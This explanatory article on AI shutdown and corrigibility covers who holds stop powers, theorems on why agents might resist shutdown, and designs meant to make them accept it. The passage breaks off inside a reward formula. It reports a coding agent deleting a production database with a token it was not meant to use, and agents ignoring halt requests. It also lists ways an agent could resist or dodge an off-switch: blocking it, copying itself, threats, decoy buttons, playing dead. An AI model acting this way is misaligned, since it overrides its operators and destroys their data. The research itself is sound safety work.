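# Who controls the off switch of an AI system, and whether the system accepts it

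## What a shutdown mechanism is and who has power over it

A shutdown mechanism is any means of halting a running AI system, from typing a command that the system is supposed to obey to cutting off its computing power. Since the mid-2010s, computer scientists and philosophers have worked on how to build systems that do not resist such a mechanism, a property they call corrigibility. Lawyers and policy researchers have studied who has the authority to order a halt and who is able to carry one out. People can rely on a shutdown only if the system does not resist it and someone has the means and the right to order it.

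Both questions have become practical with the spread of AI agents, systems that take actions over several steps towards a goal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, break a broad objective into steps by itself, change things on a computer instead of only talking to a user, and handle loosely worded instructions. Almost all of the 30 ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so the company that sells an agent is often not the company that trained its model.

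### One agent, four companies and a government

An accident in April 2026 shows how many parties can be involved in running a single agent. A coding agent deleted the whole production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Anthropic was the developer of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. The coding tool Cursor supplied the software that turned the model into an agent. PocketOS was the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work. A fourth company, Railway, hosted the database.

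*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent hit a mismatch of login credentials during a routine task. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a command to delete a storage volume. PocketOS had created that token for managing web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. Railway's interface carried out the command without requiring confirmation. Anthropic could have stopped its model from answering, PocketOS could have ended the session, and Railway could have issued tokens with narrower permissions, but nobody stepped in during the nine seconds the deletion took.

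Governments can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own tools could lose service even if their own staff were American. An agent like the one at PocketOS would have lost its model too if it had run on Fable 5, whatever its deployer wanted.

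### Three powers over a shutdown

There are three kinds of power over a shutdown mechanism. Someone who can trigger it can halt the system now. Someone who can change the shutdown condition, the rule for when the system is to stop, can decide which future events will halt it. Someone who can disable the mechanism can prevent any halt from taking effect. A laptop's owner holds all three powers, but with AI agents, different parties tend to hold them.

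Cursor and PocketOS each wrote rules on when the agent at PocketOS should stop and ask. By Crane's account, Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both barred destructive commands that the user had not requested. Either company could rewrite its own rules. A company can also disable a stop mechanism by accident. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the feature that limits what an agent may do, after an agent had deleted files and ended processes despite explicit instructions to halt. The user could still send a stop request, but the fault in Cursor's software kept it from working.

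Staufer and colleagues describe another split at HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses assemble their own agents. The business customer decides whether an agent must stop for approval before it acts. Yet Breeze was one of four products in the survey of 30 that acted autonomously and had no documented way for a user to stop them. Twenty products did document a pause or stop as of the end of 2025, though on some business platforms the only choice was to halt every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The law can also divide these powers. Perez points out that under the EU AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system shapes the condition for stopping it by writing the instructions for use. The deployer must monitor the system against those instructions and suspend its own use when it has reason to see a risk.

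Having the right to use one of these powers is also different from being able to use it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asserted stop authority, the recognised right to order a halt, but only Anthropic could switch the models off.

An AI system may also have power over its own shutdown mechanism, as people and institutions do. An agent that can change files and settings on the machine it runs on may be able to disable the mechanism, and the theory of shutdown starts from that possibility.

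### Why a goal can give a reason to avoid shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is easily shutdownable because it has no information that people could switch it off and no way to stop them. A more powerful agent might disable its off-switch, copy itself to other servers, or make threats and promises, so whether it shuts down would depend on its goal as well as on what people want.

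Theorists describe an agent's goal with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Since outcomes are usually uncertain, the agent compares actions by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. It takes the action with the highest total. This is an idealisation. Nobody writes such a function into a language model, and Thornley uses "wants" as shorthand for "acts as if it wants".

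Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down halfway at 2. There is a 50% chance that its operator will shut it down. The agent can block the shutdown with certainty, but doing so lowers its payoff by 1.

- Leave the switch alone: ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6
- Block the switch: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent therefore blocks the switch. A shutdown would lose it 8 points, so a one-in-two chance of shutdown means an expected loss of 4, and the agent can avoid that loss by giving up 1 point to block the switch. The calculation assigns no value to survival or to hostility toward the operator. In general, the agent does better by blocking whenever the probability of a shutdown, multiplied by the points it would lose, exceeds the points it gives up to block. If the chance of a shutdown were only one in ten, the expected loss would be 0.8 points and the agent would leave the switch alone.

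Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved a general form of this result. They gave an agent one utility function to use if its programmers press a shutdown button and another to use if they do not. They considered an action that sacrifices some of the agent's utility but makes a press less likely. The agent takes that action if the value it gets from shutting down is below a certain threshold. With the numbers above, the threshold is 8 and shutdown is worth only 2, so the agent takes the action.

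Raising the value of a shutdown too far causes the opposite problem. If shutdown were worth 14, an agent would get 12 by leaving the switch alone, but 13 if it could force its own shutdown by giving up 1. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press the button. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility and need no unusual assumptions about agents.

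Soares and colleagues conclude that almost any utility function gives an agent an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because the agent can score higher if it keeps operating. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and has proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. However, this incentive may not predict what an agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that staying switched on can serve one goal while harming its goals as a whole. The incentive also depends on what the agent's utility function is assumed to contain. An agent that gave enough weight to its operator's wishes might leave the switch alone.

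### What an agent that accepts shutdown has to do

For Soares and colleagues a corrigible agent meets at least four requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
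4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so any new agent it builds must be corrigible too.

Thornley sets a narrower task. He looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. He leaves out repair of the button and the design of successor agents. He keeps the requirement of competence because he expects that, if safe agents turn out to be useless, developers may choose to build useful ones that nobody can reliably shut down.

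Thorstad loosens the conditions further. He replaces the button with any request to shut down and requires the agent to comply only in specified circumstances. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because he does not assume it would be bad for an agent to encourage one when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

The strict versions keep all three powers away from the agent. The agent does not cause a button press, which leaves triggering to people. It does not prevent a press, and it repairs a broken button, so it does not disable the mechanism. It also tolerates alteration, so people can rewrite the shutdown condition along with the rest of the agent. The lists do not specify which people hold these powers.

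### Four questions about any stop

Perez comes at the subject from the institutional side and puts four questions to any arrangement for stopping a machine:

- What can people interrupt, at which point in the system, how quickly, and with what risk of further harm? He calls this the question of technical affordances.
- Who may order the interruption, under what conditions, and against whose objection? This is interruption authority.
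- What evidence is enough to justify it? He speaks here of epistemic triggers.
- Whose knowledge counts when someone starts, confirms or contests a stop? His term is epistemic standing.

The red button beside an escalator is a simple shutdown mechanism. It stops the stairs at once, anyone present may press it, the danger is in plain view, and no expertise is needed. Even so, Perez describes how, in February 2026, riders passed a man caught in a Massachusetts escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button.

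Anthropic could cut off access in response to the June order against it, and did, but the other questions had no easy answer in this case. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in statute, and said the order had not followed one. It also disputed the evidence, writing that the government had given it only a verbal description of one narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Anthropic is an interested party and the directive remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot check what the government knew. Perez considers the last question, who should have the final word on the model's safety, the central issue in the dispute. Anthropic redeployed Fable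 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the bypass.

### The holder of the button

Corrigibility research has mostly set disputes of this kind aside. In Soares and colleagues' model, the people at the button are always "the programmers", and a correction is whatever they regard as one. Thornley assumes that all humans want the same things, though he says in a footnote that this is false and raises difficult questions, which he does not take up. This is a fair simplification for a first attempt, since it separates the agent's behavior from disagreements among people. But it defines success on the assumption that a single, well-meaning party holds the button, so an agent could meet all three of Thornley's conditions and still shut down for someone who pressed the button out of malice.

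*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the failures of AI agents and their remedies, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. A principal is a party on whose behalf an agent acts. The distinction is useful, but most of the difficulty lies in deciding which principals are legitimate. An agent usually has several, including the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator that runs it and the end user, and their interests may conflict. According to the survey, deciding whose interests come first is partly a governance choice that no technical method can make.

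Perez adds that the right to stop an agent, the ability to stop it and the knowledge that it needs stopping often belong to different parties, and that the party that profits from its operation may have little incentive to interrupt it. Crane had a strong incentive to intervene and reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but by then it was too late to stop it.

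## Would a capable agent resist being switched off?

The agent at PocketOS finished its deletions before anyone could send a stop request, so nobody learned whether it would have obeyed one. Theorists have argued since 2008 about what a more capable agent would do. Many expect it to resist shutdown whatever its goal, and some have proved theorems that support this view. The philosopher David Thorstad does not dispute the proofs, but argues that they depend on assumptions about what agents want, and that nobody has defended those assumptions for the cases people fear most.

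### Survival as a means to other goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) predicted that a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so by its own values, letting someone turn it off has very low utility. He called self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that appears unless someone deliberately counteracts it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) makes an exception for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but dismisses them as irrelevant to most real systems.

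Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general idea the name instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because the same means serve many ends. Applied to shutdown, the argument has five steps:

1. An agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. In many situations, the agent can do more for that goal if it is still running than if it is off.
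3. Staying on therefore raises the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
4. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise what serves its goal and to act accordingly.
5. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to try to stay on, and so to avoid shutdown.

Bostrom expects some agents to care little about any particular copy of themselves, since software can duplicate itself and a duplicate with the same goal will do the same work. Such an agent might let its operator halt one copy while others kept running.

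In step 4, the argument moves from what would help achieve a goal to what an agent will do. Thornley's theorems give conditions under which this inference is valid.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley imagines an agent with a button that shuts it down at once when pressed. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If it leaves the button alone, people have full control over the button, and the agent expects them to press it with some probability, say 50%. Trying to prevent a press lowers that probability, say to 10%, and trying to cause one raises it, say to 90%. For the moment, the agent's choice affects only the probability of a press and not what happens afterwards, so tampering itself has no downside for the agent.

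The First Theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges its options by what it expects to follow from them.
- It does not care about tampering as such. If two histories differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button, it ranks them equally.
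- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind when probability shifts from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

An agent of this kind will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and to cause a press if it prefers one. With the probabilities above, an agent that wants to keep running has a 90% chance of doing so if it interferes and a 50% chance if it does not, and nothing else it cares about differs between the two options, so it interferes. Unlike the result by Soares and colleagues, the theorem does not assume that the agent has a utility function. The only exceptions are agents that have no preference about whether the button is pressed.

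The Second Theorem limits how often an agent can be indifferent between a short run and a long one. It keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them, and never lacks a ranking. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It may have a short run or a long one and finds between zero and five facts in either, and for runs of equal length it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. It prefers a short run with four facts to a short run with three, so it must also prefer the short run with four to the long run with two. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the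 other 30 or more, it has a preference about how long it runs, and so a reason to interfere with the button.

The problem gets worse as the agent makes finer distinctions, because ties become rarer. If it distinguished 100 levels of success instead of six, there would be 10,000 pairs and at most 100 ties. But an agent has to tell better results from worse ones to be useful.

In practice, tampering takes time, energy and computing power, which might deter an agent. The Third Theorem addresses this possibility by considering patience, the willingness to accept less now in return for more later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find no facts at the first step and 101 at the second than 50 at the first and none at the second. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down after finding 50 facts and running for one more fruitless step before shutting down. Then it must prefer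 finding nothing at first and 101 facts later to finding 50 and shutting down, so it will give up 50 facts' worth of effort to keep the button unpressed for one more step.

Thornley proves that this happens with every trade-off of this kind that a patient agent accepts, though in some cases the agent makes a sacrifice to cause a shutdown rather than prevent one. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice. Developers could train an impatient agent, but one that ignored everything beyond its next action would be of little use, and each increase in patience that made it more useful would also make it willing to sacrifice more to control the button.

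The theorems don't establish that anyone will build an agent that meets their conditions. Thornley uses them as a checklist, since an agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must break at least one condition. He looks for a condition that developers could train a useful agent to break, and whose violation would keep the agent shutdownable. On a first pass he finds none that clearly passes both tests, though he considers completeness worth exploring.

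### What training leaves open

Thornley takes an agent's preferences as given. Other researchers have studied which preferences training is likely to produce. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions, which assign a number to each state an agent can be in, favor actions that keep options open. Shutdown closes off every option, so most of these functions favor avoiding it. But developers choose reward functions to encourage the behavior they want rather than picking them at random, and one might hope that this removes the problem.

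Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that training may not prevent an agent from resisting shutdown, because many goals fit the same training data. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" explained the rewards equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

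Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or go elsewhere. The shutdown state gives its reward once, while other states give theirs every time the agent returns to them. Suppose one of these other states is a room that gives a reward of 1 at each step, and the agent values each step's reward at 90% of the one before. Staying in the room forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If shutdown gives 20, the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, so that shutdown gives 1 and the room gives 20 at each step, staying in the room is worth 200 and the agent avoids shutdown. Both sets of rewards fit the training data equally well, because neither state appeared in training.

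Each room in the new situation allows another swap. With *n* rooms, every goal that favors shutdown has *n* counterparts that disfavor it, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For nine rooms, that is at least 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that their result needs. The agent must learn a goal, and training must be equally likely to produce any goal that fits the data. The agent must give enough weight to the future, and from the new situation it must be unable to reach any state it saw in training. Rewards must also not be negative, because an agent that loses points everywhere except in the shutdown state will go there as soon as it can. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) make this last point in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* when discussing earlier work.

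### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to step 4 of the instrumental convergence argument because an agent may have other goals, such as respect for human preferences. The step holds only if staying on serves the agent's goals taken together, and nobody can know whether it does without knowing what the goals are and how much each one counts. By comparison, Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

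A defender can reply that the incentive remains even if other goals outweigh it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that stopping early must leave less achieved of any goal that takes time. This is partly a reply to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who tested the convergence thesis on agents with randomly selected desires and found that they were biased towards certain choices but not guaranteed to make them. But *The Veto Variable* concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size, which is close to Thorstad's point.

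*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that acts across several regions of the world, one of them occupied by people, and can gather resources in one region to use in another. An agent that places no value on the human region will reshape it whenever doing so helps it achieve its goals. Even an agent that places some value on the region may interfere, because what it gains elsewhere can be worth more to it. On this view, an agent will leave people alone only if its respect for them outweighs everything it could gain by overriding them.

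The two sides also disagree about where such respect would come from. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence will not by itself produce such respect. Thorstad points out that language models already understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving people tumors to speed up the research. The refusal is evidence that the model understands morality, but Bostrom's claim is about motivation, and what a chatbot says it would do is weak evidence of what it would do if it could act.

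Thorstad's objection defeats the claim that instrumental convergence alone makes resistance likely, but it gives no reason to expect agents to weigh their goals the way people would want.

### A stop request as evidence

In Thornley's set-up, nobody speaks to the agent before it decides what to do about the button. Thorstad adds a stage at which a person may ask it to shut down. The request gives the agent information, because the person may have seen a danger that the agent missed. If the danger is serious enough, even a small chance of it can make shutdown the better choice.

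The agent from the earlier example values finishing its task at 10 and stopping halfway at 2. If a stop request persuades it that continuing could cause a disaster, which it values at −100, it does better to stop when the chance of disaster is above about 7%.

The objection is that the agent will no longer prefer to keep running once someone has asked it to stop. This is compatible with all six of Thornley's conditions. If the agent now prefers that the shutdown button be pressed, the First Theorem implies that it will help bring that about. The off-switch game is based on the same idea. In this model, an agent defers to a person because it is unsure what that person wants.

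Defenders answer that the agent has to care about the disaster. If it valued the disaster at 0 instead of −100, it would carry on until the chance of disaster passed 80%. It must also believe that the person knows something it does not. An agent that had already foreseen the harm and discounted it would learn little from the request. Thorstad accepts that defenders could assume that agents are badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically. But defenders would have to state that assumption and argue for it, and Thornley's theorems contain neither the assumption nor an argument for it.

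### Wanting to comply once asked

Thorstad also doubts the third condition of the First Theorem, that the agent does not care about tampering as such. His example is a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it, but drops it when its owner says to, because it then prefers dropping it to disobeying. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. It would then rank a history in which it ignored a request below one in which it complied, even if the two were otherwise the same.

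Thornley anticipated a version of this proposal, in which developers train an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button. One of Thornley's two reasons not to rely on it is that the dislike may be too narrow. Developers can penalize an agent until it stops physically blocking the button, but it could still hide behavior that people would object to, argue them out of pressing the button, make threats, recruit other agents, build a decoy button or create versions of itself that ignore the real one. Even after training against each of these, developers might not know whether the agent had learned to dislike manipulation in general or only to avoid those particular methods. The narrower lesson is a real possibility because no simple formula defines "button manipulation".

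The other reason is that the dislike may be too weak. The agent in the earlier example gains 3 points by blocking the switch, so a dislike worth 4 points would stop it. But if it then met a task worth 100 points, with the same odds of shutdown and the same loss from blocking, it would gain 48 points by blocking, and the dislike would no longer stop it. A dislike that held throughout training could therefore fail the first time the agent saw an unusually large opportunity. The Third Theorem adds to this worry, since patient agents will accept substantial losses to control the switch, and acting against a dislike may be one of them.

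Thorstad replies that developers need to instil this particular aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. Thornley argues that it will be hard to create agents that always do what people want, but Thorstad considers an agent that sometimes fails to do so very different from one so indifferent to people that it would destroy them after an emphatic warning.

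Much of the disagreement between Thornley and Thorstad is about who has to prove what. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will leave the button alone in all likely circumstances, and he makes a good point that nobody can currently inspect an aversion closely enough to provide it. Thorstad wants a reason to think that disastrous resistance is likely. A lack of assurance is not such a reason, though it may be enough reason not to deploy a powerful agent.

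### Whether all compatible goals are equally likely

Thorstad's objection to Krakovna and Kramar is the most damaging of the four, because it undermines an assumption that their figure of *n*/(*n* + 1) depends on. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the data, so it places no constraint on an agent's goals in states it has not visited. Thorstad asks the reader to imagine coming across somebody's pet albino snake, left unattended. Most people would walk away. They could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children, but these options do not make walking away any less likely, because people have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. Capable AI models also learn general concepts, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

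The chance that the agent avoids shutdown depends heavily on how likely training makes each goal. With nine rooms, nine of the ten compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so the chance is 90% if all ten are equally likely. If training made the goal that favors shutdown a hundred times as likely as each of the other nine, the chance would be 9 in 109, or about 8%.

In his other paper, Thorstad uses the counting method to challenge the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough to offer more options than the rest of the environment, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Either designers then have an easy way to retire a dangerous agent, or a sensible agent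 would see Dreamland as little different from shutdown, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

Krakovna and Kramar present the assumption of equal likelihood as a simplification and call for research into how far it holds. A defender of the argument can drop this assumption and claim only that training sometimes produces an unintended goal that fits the data, as it did in CoinRun. Thorstad answers that such examples come mostly from very simple systems. He also concedes that current training may include too few shutdown requests for agents to learn from, in which case they would be less familiar with shutdown than with theft.

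How much the new situation differs from training also matters. Gunter and colleagues studied small changes, whereas Krakovna and Kramar had assumed a complete break. They proved that if every near-optimal way of acting in one setting leads to shutdown within a certain average number of steps, then in a sufficiently similar setting, an agent that meets a somewhat stricter standard of near-optimality will take at most about one step longer to shut down. This gives Thorstad's appeal to resemblance some mathematical support. But the proof has to exclude agents that "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown and that they can later leave. If even a small change to the setting creates such a state, an agent that used to shut down may never do so.

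### Hard in general, or hard in a catastrophe

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down whenever someone presses the button, for any reason. Thorstad disputes the narrower claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that will stop when asked, and will not try to prevent the request, in situations where its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. He calls this claim Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty, and by existential catastrophe he means human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. He accepts that experiments have found some resistance to shutdown in current models. An agent that keeps running after a stop request so that it can finish a list of sums fails Thornley's standard, but it is weak evidence for the claim Thorstad disputes.

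Both could therefore be right, since shutdown might be hard to secure in general but easier in an emergency, when the request is urgent and the reasons for it are plain. Whether it is easier depends on how the emergency came about. Thorstad's objections are strong when an agent cares about people and is about to harm them by mistake, because it then has every reason to listen. But an agent that knowingly pursues a goal disastrous for people learns nothing from being told that it is disastrous, and has no respect for them that would make it prefer to comply. Thorstad replies that nobody has shown that training is likely to produce such agents. The theorems cannot settle that question because they take an agent's preferences as given or assume how training selects them.

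## Building acceptance of shutdown into an agent's preferences

Some researchers want agents to accept shutdown even when training has given them the wrong goals. Being able to shut an agent down matters most when it does not care about people, so in their view, shutdown should not depend on the agent caring. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) present their design as a second line of defense against misalignment, a mismatch between an agent's goals and what people want. They think it may be easier to train into an agent than good values, because human values are complicated and hard to reward accurately, while the time an agent runs before shutdown is easy to observe.

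The simplest approach would be to penalize resistance, but Soares and colleagues reject it, because a penalty leaves the agent's reason to resist in place. They compare this to a toaster that burns bread, which no sensible engineer would fix by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil. They want an agent that has no reason to resist at all, and they set five requirements for its utility function:

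1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to cause one.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

"Corrigibility" (2015) lists five requirements for a utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown, but reports no known function that meets them all. The list leaves out repairing a broken shutdown button, which the paper asks of corrigible agents in general. This omission matters because a design that removes an agent's interest in the button also tends to remove its reason to keep the button working.

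### Paying the agent for being stopped

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong's remedy was to make the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would gain nothing by taking control.

The method compensates the agent for a stop. Let *U*_N be its normal utility and *U*_S its utility once someone has pressed the button. After a press, the agent receives *U*_S plus a payment θ:

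θ = max E[*U*_N | no press] − max E[*U*_S | press]

Here E means the expected value and max means the best that the agent can achieve. The agent from the earlier example values finishing its task at 10 and a stop at 2, so the payment is 8. If there is a 50% chance of a stop, and tampering with the switch costs 1 point, its options are now worth:

- Leave the switch alone: ½ × 10 + ½ × (2 + 8) = 10
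- Block the switch: 10 − 1 = 9
- Force a shutdown: (2 + 8) − 1 = 9

Soares and colleagues conclude from their theorems that an agent has an incentive to steer towards or away from a press of the off switch unless both outcomes offer it the same expected utility. If they do, the agent leaves the switch alone.

The compensation for shutdown has to be exact. If the designers set it at 7, the agent would accept any loss smaller than half a point to block the switch. At 9, the agent would accept the same loss to force a shutdown. Even a small error would therefore make tampering worthwhile for an agent that would lose almost nothing by it.

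According to *utility indifference*, an entry on the website LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein also found a flaw in the formula. Because *U*_S is subtracted, the agent's payment is larger the worse it expects to do after a stop. Suppose the agent could first make a stop look worth 0, which would raise the payment to 10, and then recover the missing 2 points afterwards. It would get 12 in total from a stop, so it would have a reason to seek one.

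Even with an exact payment and no such trick, the agent has no reason to keep the switch working. It gets 10 whether the switch works or not, so if a repair would lose it half a point, it does better to leave the switch broken. For the same reason, it is also indifferent to whether the agents it builds can be stopped. Thornley and colleagues point out that an indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible. While moving a company's records to a new server, it might delete the originals before the copies were complete, because the order matters only if someone interrupts it. Utility indifference can meet four of the five requirements, but not the one on successors.

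### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Utility indifference assumes that someone can write down the agent's utility function. Many agents instead learn by trial and error from rewards, and they may learn to avoid whatever leads to being shut down. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot that could reach its own off switch might learn to disable it.

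Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behavior instead of an event in its surroundings. During the interruption, the robot follows separate instructions, such as to stand still. They call a learning method safely interruptible if the robot still learns the behavior that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

Whether a method has this property can depend on a detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step they adjust the estimate towards a target:

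- Q-learning: *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) of any available action *a*′
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action *a*′ that the agent actually took next

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning calculates its estimate as if the best action will follow, so a forced stop does not lower it. Ignoring the discount, its estimate for going outside stays at 1. Sarsa's estimate also includes the forced stops, so it falls towards 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

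The proof requires the robot to keep exploring every situation, which constant interruptions could prevent. Pressing the button must therefore sometimes have no effect early in training, and the chance that it works rises to certainty only over time. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, but less so for a robot already working among people.

Thornley and colleagues raise two further problems. The guarantee does not cover policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's behavior towards whatever earned reward. Developers widely use these methods to train language models. In a 2017 experiment by Jan Leike and colleagues, an agent trained with a relative of Q-learning allowed shutdown, but one trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist it. Even a safely interruptible method ensures only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding a stop. The agent could still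 generalize wrongly, as the one in CoinRun did, and resist being stopped after its release. Orseau and Armstrong's method also does not address what happens to any agents the robot builds.

### No preference about how long to run

Thornley's theorems do not rule out an agent that does not rank some outcomes against each other, and he and his colleagues have based a design on this possibility. They train an agent to have preferences only between trajectories (whole runs, from start to shutdown) of the same length, a condition known as POST. Thornley's fact-finding agent would still prefer a short run with four facts to one with three, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one, even if the long one yielded a hundred facts.

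"Preference" here describes only an agent's choices. An agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. This lets POST avoid the problem of exact compensation. An agent that is precisely indifferent between two runs will favor the long one as soon as someone adds a fact to it, while a POST agent keeps choosing at random.

Thornley and colleagues argue that such an agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. They say that outside the laboratory an agent can never fix the length of its run for certain, and can only make one length more or less likely. They argue that a competent POST agent will then be neutral, meaning it will not accept a worse result at each possible length in order to change how likely the lengths are. Similarly, a person who is content to let a coin decide between two options has no reason to pay someone to bias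 the coin.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent drafting a speech for a mayor. Its run has a 60% chance of ending early, with a draft that scores 4 out of 10, and a 40% chance of ending late, with a draft that scores 9. The agent can change these chances to 30% and 70%, but this takes time and lowers both scores by a point.

- Leave the chances alone: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6
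- Change them: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5

An agent that maximizes its expected score will change the chances of shutdown. A neutral agent compares 4 with 3 and 9 with 8, and leaves the chances alone because changing them would lower its score by one point in each case.

### Training an agent to be neutral

To produce this behavior, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, collecting coins on a grid. It can press a button that makes the game last longer. The reward for a coin depends on how often the agent has already chosen a game of that length:

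reward = λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

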